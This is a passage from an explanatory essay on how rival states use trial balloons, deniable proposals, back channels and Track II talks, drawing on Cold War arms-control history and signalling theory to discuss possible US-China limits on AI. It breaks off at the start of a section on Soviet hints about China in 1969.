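# Deniable Signals and Unofficial Channels Between Rival States: Cold War Arms Control and Limits on AI

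## Why rivals sound each other out before proposing limits

A sounding is an attempt by one government to learn, before making a formal offer, whether a rival would accept it. Some of the best-documented soundings passed between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The two countries built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and from the 1950s they also tried, on and off, to agree on limits. Part of that work took place in formal talks, but much of it happened elsewhere. Officials floated ideas in public to see the reaction, and negotiators passed on offers that their governments could later disown. Scientists from both countries also met privately to work on problems that had stalled the diplomats. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about artificial intelligence (AI), many commentators compared the meeting to the nuclear negotiations.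 According to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, an essay in a newsletter on China and technology, few of them seemed to have read much of the history.

### The problem of the first offer

Suppose a government wants its rival to open twenty military sites a year to foreign inspectors, but would settle for eight. If it proposes twenty in public, it may get a refusal and never learn that the rival would have accepted ten. If it proposes eight, the rival knows what it would accept and will bargain down from there. Raising the number again is difficult because negotiators in formal talks generally treat concessions as permanent. Pruitt (2008), in *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*, quotes a book by the strategist Fred Iklé for the rule "that concessions must not be withdrawn."

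Leaders who make an offer to a rival also face critics at home. Negotiators have to concede something to reach any agreement, but their own side, the other side and onlookers all tend to see a concession as weakness. Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, takes this dilemma from earlier research on bargaining in front of an audience. In American politics, even meeting a rival could look weak. In May 1960 a Paris summit between President Dwight Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. A month later John F. Kennedy, who was running for president, said in a speech that Eisenhower had "tried smiling at the Russians" as a substitute for policy. Once in office, Kennedy faced similar pressure himself. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified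 American records, judge that testimony against a nuclear test ban from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, would have doomed it in the Senate. Khrushchev's generals also pressed him to end a pause in testing, and in September 1961 he did.

Talks with a rival can also alarm allies. China was building its first nuclear bomb in 1963, and its leaders saw the Soviet Union's part in the test-ban talks as a move against them. Burr and Montford conclude that the resulting treaty deepened the split between China and the Soviet Union. Western Europeans worried that the United States would not risk its own destruction to defend them, and a deal between Washington and Moscow made without them could easily have added to that worry.

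Rivals also have reason to avoid provoking a refusal, because a leader who has rejected an idea on moral grounds has more to take back than one who has said nothing. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to forgo a race in missile defences. Kosygin replied angrily that "defense is moral, aggression is immoral!" The two governments did not sign a treaty limiting those defences until 1972.

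The government that receives an open offer also cannot tell whether it is serious. Eisenhower told his National Security Council in 1954 that accepting a moratorium on nuclear tests could "put [the Russians] on the spot." The Soviet government did much the same to him in March 1958, when it announced that it was halting its own tests. The announcement worked, at least for a while. Under heavy pressure, Eisenhower agreed to a conference of scientists on how to detect tests and then to a one-year halt. So an open proposal can succeed, but a government that has used such proposals for propaganda will suspect its rival of doing the same.

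### Arms control, verification and three treaties

Arms control is agreement between rivals to limit the number, type, location or testing of their weapons. Unlike disarmament, it leaves both sides armed, and they usually remain rivals. Verification is how each side checks that the other keeps the agreement. According to Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, it lets countries pursue shared commitments with more confidence that others are upholding them. Countries do much of this checking from a distance, with satellites that photograph missile silos or instruments that record tremors in the ground. In an on-site inspection, foreign inspectors visit a place where one side suspects a breach.

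Inspection makes the first-offer problem worse because a government that agrees to it exposes its military capabilities as well as its bargaining position. American negotiators in the test-ban talks wanted inspectors on Soviet soil because they doubted that distant instruments alone could always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev treated the demand as a cover for spying. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

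Three agreements matter most for the history of Cold War soundings:

- **Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963.** The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, and remained free to test underground.
- **Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972.** The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to keep no more than two sites, later one, for interceptors that shoot down incoming long-range missiles.
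- **Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987.** The same two countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors check.

### Who speaks, who hears and who can deny it

Governments that do not want to make the first offer openly can choose among several channels, which differ mainly in how many people hear the message and how much of it the government can later disown.

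| Channel | Who speaks | Who hears | What the government can deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial balloon | An unnamed official, a legislator, a columnist or a retired adviser, in public | Everyone, including allies and voters | That the idea came from the government |
| Deniable proposal | A negotiator or go-between, in private, with a specific offer | One or a few people on the other side | That it made the offer, or that the speaker had authority |
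| Back channel | A leader or a trusted aide, bypassing the official negotiators | The rival leader or a trusted aide | That the talks exist, for as long as the secret holds |
| Track II | Private experts | Private experts from the rival state, and the officials they brief afterwards | Responsibility for anything the experts say |
| Track 1.5 | Private experts, with officials acting in a personal capacity | The same mixture on the other side | That the officials spoke for the government |

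A leader whose secret talks come to light can, according to Pruitt, say that the report is wrong, that it concerns some other, innocent event, or that the people involved had no authority to talk. Public hostility also helps hide the talks. Gerry Adams, the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Fein, exchanged messages with the British government through intermediaries in the 1980s and 1990s while his public statements stayed as fiery as before.

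In practice the channels overlap. In 1985 the South African justice minister, Jacobus Coetsee, opened a discreet contact with the imprisoned Nelson Mandela and only later told the president, P. W. Botha, who then authorised the talks and insisted that other ministers not be told. Wanis-St. John distinguishes Track II from back channels by authority. Track II participants cannot commit their governments, and if they acquire an official mandate while the talks stay secret, they are running a back channel. The difference between Track II and Track 1.5 is even less clear. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, an overview from an organisation that funds such meetings, treats many Track II dialogues as effectively Track 1.5, because both sides expect the participants to brief their governments. One person interviewed for it described officials who ask Track II participants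 to float an idea privately, as a "trial balloon", so that diplomats can find out whether it is worth raising formally.

None of these channels removes every risk of making a first offer. A private channel deals best with the problem of the twenty sites and the eight. People in secret talks usually understand that only formal talks produce binding decisions, Pruitt observes, so a government can mention eight and withdraw the number if the other side shows no interest. Secrecy also keeps allies and domestic critics out, but only for a time. *The Pros and Cons of Back-Channel Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, warns that critics may attack an agreement all the harder once they learn how leaders reached it. A trial balloon is already public, so no secret can come out, but it frightens the same allies and angers the same legislators as an open proposal would, if somewhat less.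 A rival also cannot hold a government to a message that the government can deny, which raises the question, central to signalling theory, of why anyone should believe such a message.

### Telling whether a sounding worked

A sounding advanced an understanding if, as a result, a government changed its negotiating position, negotiators changed the text of a treaty, or formal talks became possible. It had no effect if the rival heard the idea and none of this followed. It backfired if it left the parties further apart or gave one of them a propaganda or bargaining advantage over the other.

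Whether a back channel seems to have succeeded can depend on when it is judged. In 1993 Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) negotiated secretly in Norway, and after twelve meetings they reached an agreement, which they announced on the White House lawn. That channel advanced an understanding. Israeli and PLO leaders kept using secret channels from 1994 to 1996, but Wanis-St. John concludes that this reliance did not bring a peaceful settlement and "only created the need for further back channels."

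The test also leaves out trust, friendship and a better understanding of how the other side thinks, which participants in unofficial talks tend to value highly. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, distinguish direct influence on a government's policy from indirect influence on the climate of opinion around it. They think the Pugwash meetings, where scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 on, arguably influenced opinion and may have influenced policy directly too. Only direct influence would reliably register as an advance, so the test probably underrates such slow work. Nor does it measure whether an understanding did any good. The 1963 treaty ended American and Soviet testing in the atmosphere, a real gain for public health, but it also made underground tests routine, which in Burr and Montford's view made it easier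 for both countries to go on developing weapons.

It is hard to tell how much secret messages contributed to the 1963 treaty, because several other things happened before the Moscow talks that produced it. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had renewed the fear of nuclear war, and the Soviet quarrel with China was growing worse. Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, exchanged secret messages, and in June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington. Burr and Montford credit the messages and the speech with breaking the ice, which is plausible but can't be tested. In Pruitt's theory, adversaries start to communicate when they see the conflict as hopeless, damaging or risky and have some hope of an acceptable deal. Open talks would also go better under those conditions, so a secret channel may be partly a symptom of an approaching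 agreement.

Wanis-St. John offers a partial answer. Israelis and Palestinians often held open and secret talks at the same time, with the same leaders and the same conflict, and the secret talks reached agreements when the open ones did not. This comparison is better evidence than a single success, but it is weaker for 1993 because, as Pruitt notes, the PLO took no part in the open talks in Washington.

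The records are a further difficulty, because governments still keep many nuclear documents secret and several accounts of Pugwash come from its members or people close to it. Wanis-St. John complains that memoirs of the Middle East talks assign blame and take credit to the detriment of analysis. Founders Pledge, which has its own reasons to think well of unofficial talks, concedes that self-promotion makes some of the claims for them hard to evaluate. Its overview is careful not to overstate the influence of one such contact. Henry Kissinger, later Richard Nixon's national security adviser, attended Pugwash meetings in the 1960s, and in 1967 a contact he had made through them told him in Prague that Moscow feared a rapprochement between the United States and China. The overview does not trace Nixon's opening to China to that conversation, since Kissinger could have reached the same idea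 from his study of the European balance of power.

Historians are also much more likely to hear about soundings that had dramatic results. Those that led to a treaty appear in memoirs and sometimes in prize citations; Pugwash, for example, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Those that backfired spectacularly make the news. When someone floats an idea in private and nothing happens, neither side has much reason to mention it, and researchers cannot study a channel nobody has revealed. The known cases therefore overstate how often soundings make any difference, and probably how often they help. Statistical comparisons may also suffer from selection bias. The political scientist Tobias Böhmelt estimated that combined official and unofficial mediation was about 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone. Founders Pledge treats this as weak evidence, partly because unofficial talks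 may be more common in conflicts that were easier to settle anyway.

### What a limit on AI could mean

An AI limit is any agreed restraint on building, testing, using or releasing advanced AI. One example is a duty to warn the other side of a serious incident, and Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such alerts. Another is a duty to test frontier models, the most capable in existence at the time, before their release. So far the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has spoken only of exchanging best practices for such tests, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A limit could also be a waiting period before a company releases a much stronger model or uses it to build the next one, or a ban on a single use. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,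 Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that the two presidents agreed in November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work. The first-offer problem applies to most of these limits. President Donald Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. If China publicly proposed a waiting period, many in Washington would see an attempt to catch up, and if the United States proposed one, Beijing could see an attempt to freeze the race while the Americans were ahead. Each government also has trouble seeing what the other's software can do, and may overestimate it. Asking privately what the other side would accept, and how it would let anyone check,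 commits neither government to much.

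## How a message that can be disowned still carries information

Political scientists who study why rivals believe each other have mostly looked at threats, because in a crisis each side wants to know whether the other would fight. An offer to compromise raises a similar question about whether the sender means it, although the sender's reasons for lying are different.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

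Cheap talk is a message that the sender can send without effort or penalty, whether it is true or false. Between two sides whose interests are completely opposed, it conveys nothing, because the receiver should ignore anything the sender wants believed. Cheap talk becomes more informative as the two sides' interests overlap. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, explains this with a job interview. An applicant for a well-paid job will exaggerate his experience if the employer cannot check it. But an inexperienced applicant for a pilot's job has a good reason to be honest, since he would have to fly the plane.

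A costly signal is an act or statement whose cost would deter a sender who did not mean it. If a message costs $100 to send, and the receiver draws a conclusion from the sender's willingness to pay, the signal is costly. If the message is free but leads the receiver to take $100 from the sender, game theorists call it cheap talk, even though the sender loses the same amount. Trager's case for believing private diplomacy rests on this distinction. A free message can be informative if the sender has reason to fear the reaction to it.

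Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two kinds of costly signal. A leader who ties his hands makes a commitment that would be painful to break. A president who promises on television to defend a city, for example, will have to face the voters if he abandons it. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, called such penalties audience costs and argued that they grow as a public confrontation goes on. A leader who sinks costs takes on an expense at once, whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, but they also run a greater risk of war, because they may be unable to retreat when the rival stands firm.

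Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that a real mobilisation has two effects at once. The government pays for it whether or not war follows, and the government also becomes more likely to win a war, which makes fighting more attractive. When Slantchev allowed for both effects, bluffing became possible again.

Governments can make an arms-control offer more credible in the same ways. A leader who announces that he will accept foreign inspectors ties his hands. A leader who stops testing weapons before the rival has agreed to anything sinks a cost, if stopping is a sacrifice. The Soviet testing halt of March 1958 was a doubtful case because Soviet scientists had just finished a series of tests.

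Leaders have kept sending deniable messages, and their rivals have sometimes acted on them, although the standard account implies that rivals should ignore such messages. A deniable message can't bind anyone, and the sender gives up almost nothing by sending it. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that words are "not inherently credible when they emanate from an adversary."

### Why rivals sometimes believe private words

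In the autumn of 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately, and vaguely, that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, had made no promise or public statement and had spent nothing. Yet Russia afterwards expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary, and a Russian diplomat named Kartsov wrote that his government had dropped the idea of declaring war because of Bismarck's warning.

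Trager argues that Germany took a risk by speaking. If the Russians believed the reply, they might look for other allies, build up their army or become less helpful on other things Germany wanted. A German government that cared little about Austria would have had no reason to run that risk, so the Russians could infer that this one cared a good deal. The argument works only where the receiver can react in ways that hurt the sender, as great powers usually can by arming or realigning.

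Trager's model also implies that a government determined to fight may keep quiet, because a warning would give its rival time to prepare. The rival then cannot tell it from a government that does not care, and the two sides can end up at war over a demand the rival would have met. In his simulations, private talk still made conflict less likely overall. But anyone who sends a sounding and hears nothing back will find the silence hard to interpret.

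The political scientist Robert Jervis had addressed these questions forty years earlier in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). He distinguished information that a sender can manipulate from information that it cannot, and asked why anyone should believe the first kind. Trager lists several of his answers. Some leaders dislike lying. Governments that benefit from a working diplomatic system have an interest in keeping it mostly honest. A lie can also change the liar's own situation. For example, a government that falsely professes hostility may provoke its rival into arming, which gives it a real reason to be hostile. Jervis and others also pointed to reputation, since a government caught bluffing in private will find it harder to use private diplomacy the next time. The political scientist Anne Sartori later developed this argument into a full theory.

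Jervis also saw a use for ambiguity, since a sender whose message has two possible meanings can fall back on the innocent one if the reaction is bad, and so can probe a rival at little risk. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from reputation, because rivals can hardly catch a government in a bluff if it can plausibly maintain that it never said anything. A concern for reputation therefore lends more credibility to a plain private statement than to a deniable one. Bismarck's reply was vague, but the Russians knew it came from the German government. A hint from a go-between of uncertain standing would have told them less.

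All of these arguments concern the sender, but Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) considers the receiver, who also has a public at home. A leader who gives way to a public threat loses face, so he may hold out even when he would rather concede. A private threat is less credible but easier to yield to, and in Kurizaki's model it can be just as compelling as a fully credible public one. The same should hold for offers. A leader whose generals and newspapers would make him reject a proposal in public might be able to accept it in private. Secrecy may therefore change what the rival is willing to do as well as what the sender can learn.

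A private concession can be easier to believe than a threat, which the sender has reason to exaggerate. A government that has publicly asked for twenty inspections a year weakens its position by privately mentioning eight, and it would have little reason to do so if it would really hold out for twenty. By Trager's logic, the rival can believe the concession because being believed hurts the sender. The reasoning fails if the sender only wants to find out the rival's number, or to embarrass the rival later by publishing its answer, and governments have suspected each other of both.

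Cheap talk is also more effective in bargaining models when the uncertainty is about terms. *Policy Bargaining and Militarized Conflict* (Bils and Spaniel, 2017) models two sides that are unsure which policy the other prefers, rather than how strong the other is or how much it minds fighting. Cheap talk beforehand could then prevent wars and make agreements efficient. Most soundings are about terms, so this result is more relevant to them than the literature on threats, though it comes from a mathematical model and not from any recorded negotiation.

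### Paying for a signal in secret

Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017), in *Covert Communication*, studied American and Soviet covert aid to the warring sides in Angola and Afghanistan, and argued that both superpowers used it partly to show resolve to each other. Each could detect much of what the other was doing, even while the public could not. They argued that such a signal might be credible because covert aid uses up money and weapons that the sender cannot recover, risks a counter-move by the other side, and exposes the leader to trouble at home if the operation becomes public.

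O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, found the argument that covert aid shows resolve persuasive, but pointed out that open intervention costs more, risks more escalation, and exposes a leader to more political risk at home. Leaders often choose covert aid to avoid escalation, and a leader who hides an operation may be one who would abandon it if the public found out, so a rival could just as well read secrecy as weakness. Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that this depends on what else the leader could have done. If open intervention was out of the question, the rival will compare covert aid with doing nothing and see it as bold. O'Rourke doubted that this condition held often. She counted 66 covert and 6 overt American attempts at regime change during the Cold War, and judged that in most of them Washington could have invaded but thought the stakes too low. According to Lawfare's review,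 Carson took a middle position in his later book *Secret Wars*, arguing that covert intervention conveys both moderate resolve and moderate restraint, and that this mixture helps rivals keep a war limited.

Of Carson and Yarhi-Milo's three reasons, only the risk at home applies strongly to soundings, because sending a message does not use up weapons and a private offer seldom provokes a military response. A president whose opponents would attack him for a private offer takes a political risk by making it, and a rival who understands his politics can see that. If a leader could disown the messenger without embarrassment, the message reveals very little about the leader. A message from a trusted aide is easier to believe because the aide is harder to disown. Easy deniability was one difficulty with the missile deal that an American and a Soviet negotiator worked out on their "walk in the woods"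 in 1982.

### An illustration of the trade-off

Some invented numbers make it easier to see when a deniable message is worth sending. Suppose that an agreement is worth G = 10 to a government, and that a refused open offer costs it C = 15 in lost face, alarmed allies and a weaker bargaining position. The rival is willing to agree with probability p. An open offer then has an expected value of

pG − (1 − p)C

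which with these numbers is 25p − 15. The government should make the offer only if it thinks the rival more than 60% likely to accept.

A deniable message brings in two more quantities. The rival takes it seriously with probability s, and a failed sounding becomes public with probability l, in which case it does as much damage as an open refusal. The sounding succeeds only if the rival is willing and also takes the message seriously, which happens with probability ps. Its expected value is

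psG − (1 − ps)lC

If s = 0.5 and l = 0.2, this comes to 6.5p − 3, which is positive when p is above about 0.46 and exceeds the value of the open offer when p is below about 0.65. The government should therefore say nothing if p is below about 0.46, send the deniable message if p is between the two thresholds, and make its offer openly if p is above about 0.65. The table gives the expected value of each choice, with saying nothing worth zero.

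| Chance that the rival is willing (p) | Open offer | Deniable: s = 0.5, l = 0.2 | Deniable, more likely to leak: s = 0.5, l = 0.5 | Deniable, less believable: s = 0.25, l = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −5.00 | −0.40 | −4.00 | −1.70 |
| 0.55 | −1.25 | 0.58 | −2.69 | −1.21 |
| 0.80 | 5.00 | 2.20 | −0.50 | −0.40 |

If the chance of a leak rises to 0.5, the value of the deniable message becomes 8.75p − 7.5, which is positive only when p is above about 0.86. At those values of p the open offer is far better, so the deniable message is never the best choice. The same is true if the leak risk stays at 0.2 but the rival takes the message seriously only a quarter of the time, because the value is then 3.25p − 3, which is positive only when p is above about 0.92.

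There is a quick test for any other values. At p = 0.6 the open offer exactly breaks even. If the deniable message is not worth more than zero at that point, it is never the best choice, because at lower values of p it does worse still and at higher values the open offer gains faster. For any G and C the test reduces to

l < sG / (G + (1 − s)C)

If the rival takes the message seriously half the time (s = 0.5), the leak risk has to stay below about 29%. A sender who runs a 5% risk of exposure needs the rival to take the message seriously only about 12% of the time. That figure rises to 38% at a 20% risk and 71% at a 50% risk. Sending an obscure go-between instead of a known aide trades credibility for deniability. It lowers the risk of exposure but also the chance that the rival listens, so it helps the sender only if the drop in that chance is small enough.

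A sender also learns little from silence. In 200 soundings with p = 0.55 and s = 0.5, the rival would be willing and respond in 55, be willing but not take the message seriously in another 55, and be unwilling in the remaining 90. The sender cannot tell the last two groups apart. After a silence, its estimate of the rival's willingness should fall from 55% to about 38%, so if it treats the silence as refusal, it will give up on a willing rival more than a third of the time.

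The arithmetic does not account for what a sounding reveals. Even a successful one exposes the sender's fallback position, which may make the eventual agreement worth less than 10. But if Kurizaki is right about loss of face, a rival is more likely to accept in private than in public, which would widen the range in which a deniable message is best. The formula also assumes that a rival who takes a message seriously understands it correctly, but in the 1962–63 dispute over test-ban inspections, the two sides disagreed about how many inspections the Americans had offered.

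### Evidence from the Berlin crisis

Between 1958 and 1963 the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. In August 1961 the East Germans began building the Wall, and that October American and Soviet tanks faced each other across a checkpoint. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, used over 18,000 declassified documents to compare how much Soviet deeds, private words and public words affected the White House during this crisis.

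Their April 2018 manuscript, whose figures differ slightly from the published ones, describes the design in detail. They used nearly 4,000 classified State Department cables for private statements, about 10,700 broadcasts and press statements recorded by the CIA's monitoring service for public statements, and about 3,700 internal White House papers on Berlin for American leaders' perceptions. For actions, they searched *New York Times* reports and found 91 hostile acts, 81 of which were cases of soldiers detaining or halting military convoys. They then read several hundred passages from each collection of documents and marked whether each one expressed a Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin or, in the White House papers, showed that American leaders perceived one. A statistical model trained on those passages classified the rest. They then counted the documents that met this test each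 week and estimated whether the White House worried more in weeks when the Soviets had made more threats of a given kind.

Hostile acts had the largest effect on White House concern, followed by private threats and then public threats. In the manuscript's estimates for statements by senior Soviet officials, one more hostile act went with a long-run rise of about 12% to 15% in the number of White House papers expressing worry. One more private threat went with a rise of about 5% to 8%, and one more public threat with a rise of 2% to 3%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The weak result for public threats is surprising because, under the theory of audience costs, they should have a much larger effect than private ones.

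Katagiri and Min explain this by the noise in public statements. A leader who speaks in public addresses his citizens, his allies and his rival at once, so the rival's analysts have to guess which words are meant for them. A private message is addressed only to the rival. Soviet public statements did vary more in how threatening they were than private ones. Katagiri and Min also describe a case from outside their data. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, Richard Nixon's administration put American forces on high alert to show resolve to Moscow, and the news spread quickly. The alert baffled Soviet leaders, many of whom concluded that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. Private messages had to clear up the confusion.

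This is good evidence that governments listen to private words, but it has limited bearing on soundings. Katagiri and Min measured how strongly American officials believed the Soviets would use force, and a government that believes private threats may still doubt private concessions. Threats and promises of restraint also serve different purposes in the model in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, where threats are useful in most disputes because they can win better terms, while a promise not to attack is needed only if war would otherwise break out. One kind of signal can also weaken the other. Katagiri and Min mention that Kennedy weakened his later statements in Soviet eyes by suggesting that he could accept a permanent division of Berlin.

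The private messages in the study were not deniable either. In December 1963, for example, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, read an American official a complaint about soldiers throwing stones at East German border guards. He delivered it in confidence and made clear that Moscow did not intend to publish it, but he was speaking on instructions. The files therefore support Kurizaki's argument for secrecy better than they support any argument for deniable messages.

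The comparison between channels may also be uneven. The cables contain only the private remarks that American diplomats thought worth reporting to Washington, whereas the monitoring service recorded almost everything that the Soviet press and radio put out. That selection could explain some of the advantage of private words. The estimates also rest on events that happened close together. Katagiri and Min allowed for elections, other US-Soviet disputes and the change of president, but a third event could still have prompted both a Soviet threat and American alarm. The crisis was unusually long and dangerous, and the study covers only one government's reactions. The ranking is still plausible, and the gap between deeds and words is wide enough that it would probably remain with better data.

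In an article written around the time of Donald Trump's talks with the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, Min argued that the higher the level at which talks begin, the less likely they are to stay private and the more the leaders will posture. That gives governments a reason to let lower-ranking people sound out a rival first, even though the rival will find a leader's word easier to believe.

Experiments, unlike archives, can isolate the effect of a signal. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon presented hypothetical crises to members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. Both tied hands and sunk costs made the politicians think a country more resolved. The weight they gave a signal varied with their general outlook on foreign policy, but military or political experience made little difference. In the invented example above, s therefore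 depends on who receives the message as well as how it is sent, so a change of leader in the rival state could suddenly make a familiar channel more or less useful.

Researchers have also tested whether a denial helps once the secret is out. *Denying the Obvious* (2024) compared reactions to an attack that the attacker admits and one that it denies even though everyone knows who did it. The denial significantly reduced the pressure to escalate, whereas an earlier study by Pischedda and Cheon (2023) had found no such effect. Both studies concern attacks, but if the newer result also holds for offers, a leader whose private proposal leaks could limit the damage by denying it, even without convincing anyone. The loss from exposure would then be smaller than the 15 assumed in the illustration.

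## Trial balloons: ideas floated in public without commitment

A trial balloon has to come from someone close enough to power for the rival to pay attention, but far enough away for the government to disown him. He might be a columnist, a legislator or a minister from a smaller allied country. Victor Louis, a Soviet citizen who wrote for the London *Evening News*, was well suited to this role. According to his obituary in The Independent, he did not belong to the Communist Party and never took money from the KGB, the Soviet security service, but he worked successfully for the KGB, the Foreign Ministry and the Soviet leadership. Other accounts call him a KGB agent. He was useful because foreign readers could not be sure which was true.

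Once the idea is out, the government reads the reactions and then adopts or drops the idea. Newspapers and allies react within days, but the rival's leaders, whose view the government most wants, may not react at all. Dropping the idea can also be awkward if it has won supporters.

The main problem with a trial balloon is that it is public. It reaches every audience at once, as Soviet public statements on Berlin did, so the rival cannot tell whether the sender is sounding it out or appealing to another audience. The wording seldom settles this, because a government can publish the same proposal whether it wants an agreement or public approval.

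### Poland's nuclear-free zone, 1957–58

On 2 October 1957 Poland's foreign minister, Adam Rapacki, told the United Nations General Assembly that Poland would ban nuclear weapons from its territory if both German states did the same. Czechoslovakia offered to join. Rapacki was speaking for his government, so the plan was an open Polish proposal, but it could also serve as a trial balloon for the Soviet Union. Moscow could take the plan up if it was popular, and if it failed, the failure would be attributed to Poland.

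Polish officials had been working on the idea since late 1955. In September 1956 they gave the Soviet government a memorandum on it, and Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin used parts of it in a disarmament speech that November. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *File note of Department of International Political and Economic Organizations* (1958), Rapacki told the UN that Poland had agreed on the initiative with the other members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. The top-secret *File Note of Foreign Minister A. Rapacki* (1958) records that the detailed version of the plan came out of talks in Moscow from 28 January to 2 February 1958. Rapacki intended to show the text unofficially to the Soviet ambassador two days before handing it to Western ambassadors, in case Moscow had further remarks.

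Poland also had its own aims. It wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West Germany, win Western recognition of its disputed border with East Germany, and gain some independence from Moscow, according to the Wilson Center's *Polish Perspectives on the Rapacki Plan for the Denuclearization of Central Europe*, an introduction to translated Polish records. Polish diplomats tried to keep the plan from looking like a campaign. They asked Bulgaria to delay a similar proposal for the Balkans and tried to stop a large Czechoslovak propaganda effort because they believed the West was taking the plan seriously. Most likely, Poland wrote the plan and the Soviet Union could veto it.

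American officials privately believed something similar. In a secret telegram to the American mission at NATO on 21 January 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that he had received reports that the plan was a Polish initiative "cleared in advance with Soviets". He thought Poland might fear that nuclear weapons in West Germany would lead Moscow to demand nuclear bases on Polish soil. The telegram is published in the State Department's collection of diplomatic records, *FRUS, 1958-60*.

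Dulles rejected the plan anyway. Since 1954 NATO had counted on nuclear weapons to offset the much larger Soviet conventional forces, and he doubted that Americans would accept keeping large numbers of troops in Germany without such weapons. He also doubted that anyone could enforce a ban on warheads alone. The plan would restrict only one NATO member, and he thought it would help make the division of Germany permanent.

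The plan's popularity gave Dulles another reason to oppose it. It had attracted little attention until Bulganin endorsed it in letters to Western leaders in December 1957. By January, Western interest had grown enough that Dulles wanted NATO governments to adopt a common line, and he told them that the "real problem" was public opinion. In *Correspondence Extract No. 549 from Washington to Comrade Rapacki* (1958), Poland's ambassador in Washington, Romuald Spasowski, reported that the plan's popularity in Western Europe, especially in Scandinavia, had surprised the Americans. He added that nobody questioned the plan's Polish origin or its sincerity, but that he sensed some suspicion of a wider Soviet scheme.

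In public, though, the State Department generally avoided calling the plan Polish. Jerzy Michałowski, Poland's representative at the UN, thought this was because a Soviet proposal was easier to attack as propaganda, according to his report in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Unsigned File Note* (1958). His explanation is second-hand, since he had spoken to no American officials in the previous two weeks and was relaying the opinions of other diplomats and journalists. It does fit Dulles's advice to allies, which stressed how much the plan resembled other Soviet-bloc initiatives.

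Some of Eisenhower's advisers wanted to use the plan. Harold Stassen, his disarmament adviser, thought it a suitable subject for talks because it was popular, limited in area and free of old quarrels. Spasowski heard that officials had considered a smaller zone that would leave out the west bank of the Rhine. Dulles prevailed, with the support of Vice-President Richard Nixon and the Pentagon.

Poland delivered the details in a memorandum of 14 February, three weeks after Dulles sent his verdict. In it, Rapacki offered inspection on the ground and from the air, possibly by officials appointed by NATO and the Warsaw Pact. He also suggested that countries could make separate declarations instead of signing one treaty, so that West Germany would not have to sign alongside East Germany, which it did not recognise. Moscow had reviewed the text beforehand, so Western governments could infer that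 it would tolerate foreign inspectors in three allied countries, if not on its own soil. This information was useful but did not change their answer. The United States refused on 3 May and Britain on 17 May. Two days later the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the House of Commons that none of Britain's NATO allies favoured the plan in its present form, according to UK Parliament records.

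NATO would probably have refused a private offer too, because its main objection was to losing its nuclear weapons in Germany. But a private offer might have let the officials who were considering a smaller zone discuss one without appearing to give in to a Soviet campaign.

Poland published a revised plan in November 1958. Within days Khrushchev opened the Berlin crisis, and NATO's council discussed the new version as one of several "related Soviet moves" in Central Europe, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1958). Poland tried again in the early 1960s. Its diplomats knew by then that the plan had little chance of success but still found it a useful tool of foreign policy, according to *Próby wznowienia Planu Rapackiego przez dyplomację polską w pierwszej połowie lat sześćdziesiątych*, a study based on the foreign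 ministry's files. The Wilson Center credits the plan with helping to inspire later regional bans on nuclear weapons. For example, the 1967 treaty that bans them from Latin America has a protocol in which the nuclear powers promise not to use them against its members, a promise Rapacki had also sought.

### The Soviet hints about China, 1969

In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet soldiers fought over a border island in the Ussuri River, and more clashes followed. Moscow wanted negotiations, but China would discuss little beyond river navigation unless Moscow first admitted that the nineteenth-century border treaties were "unequal".

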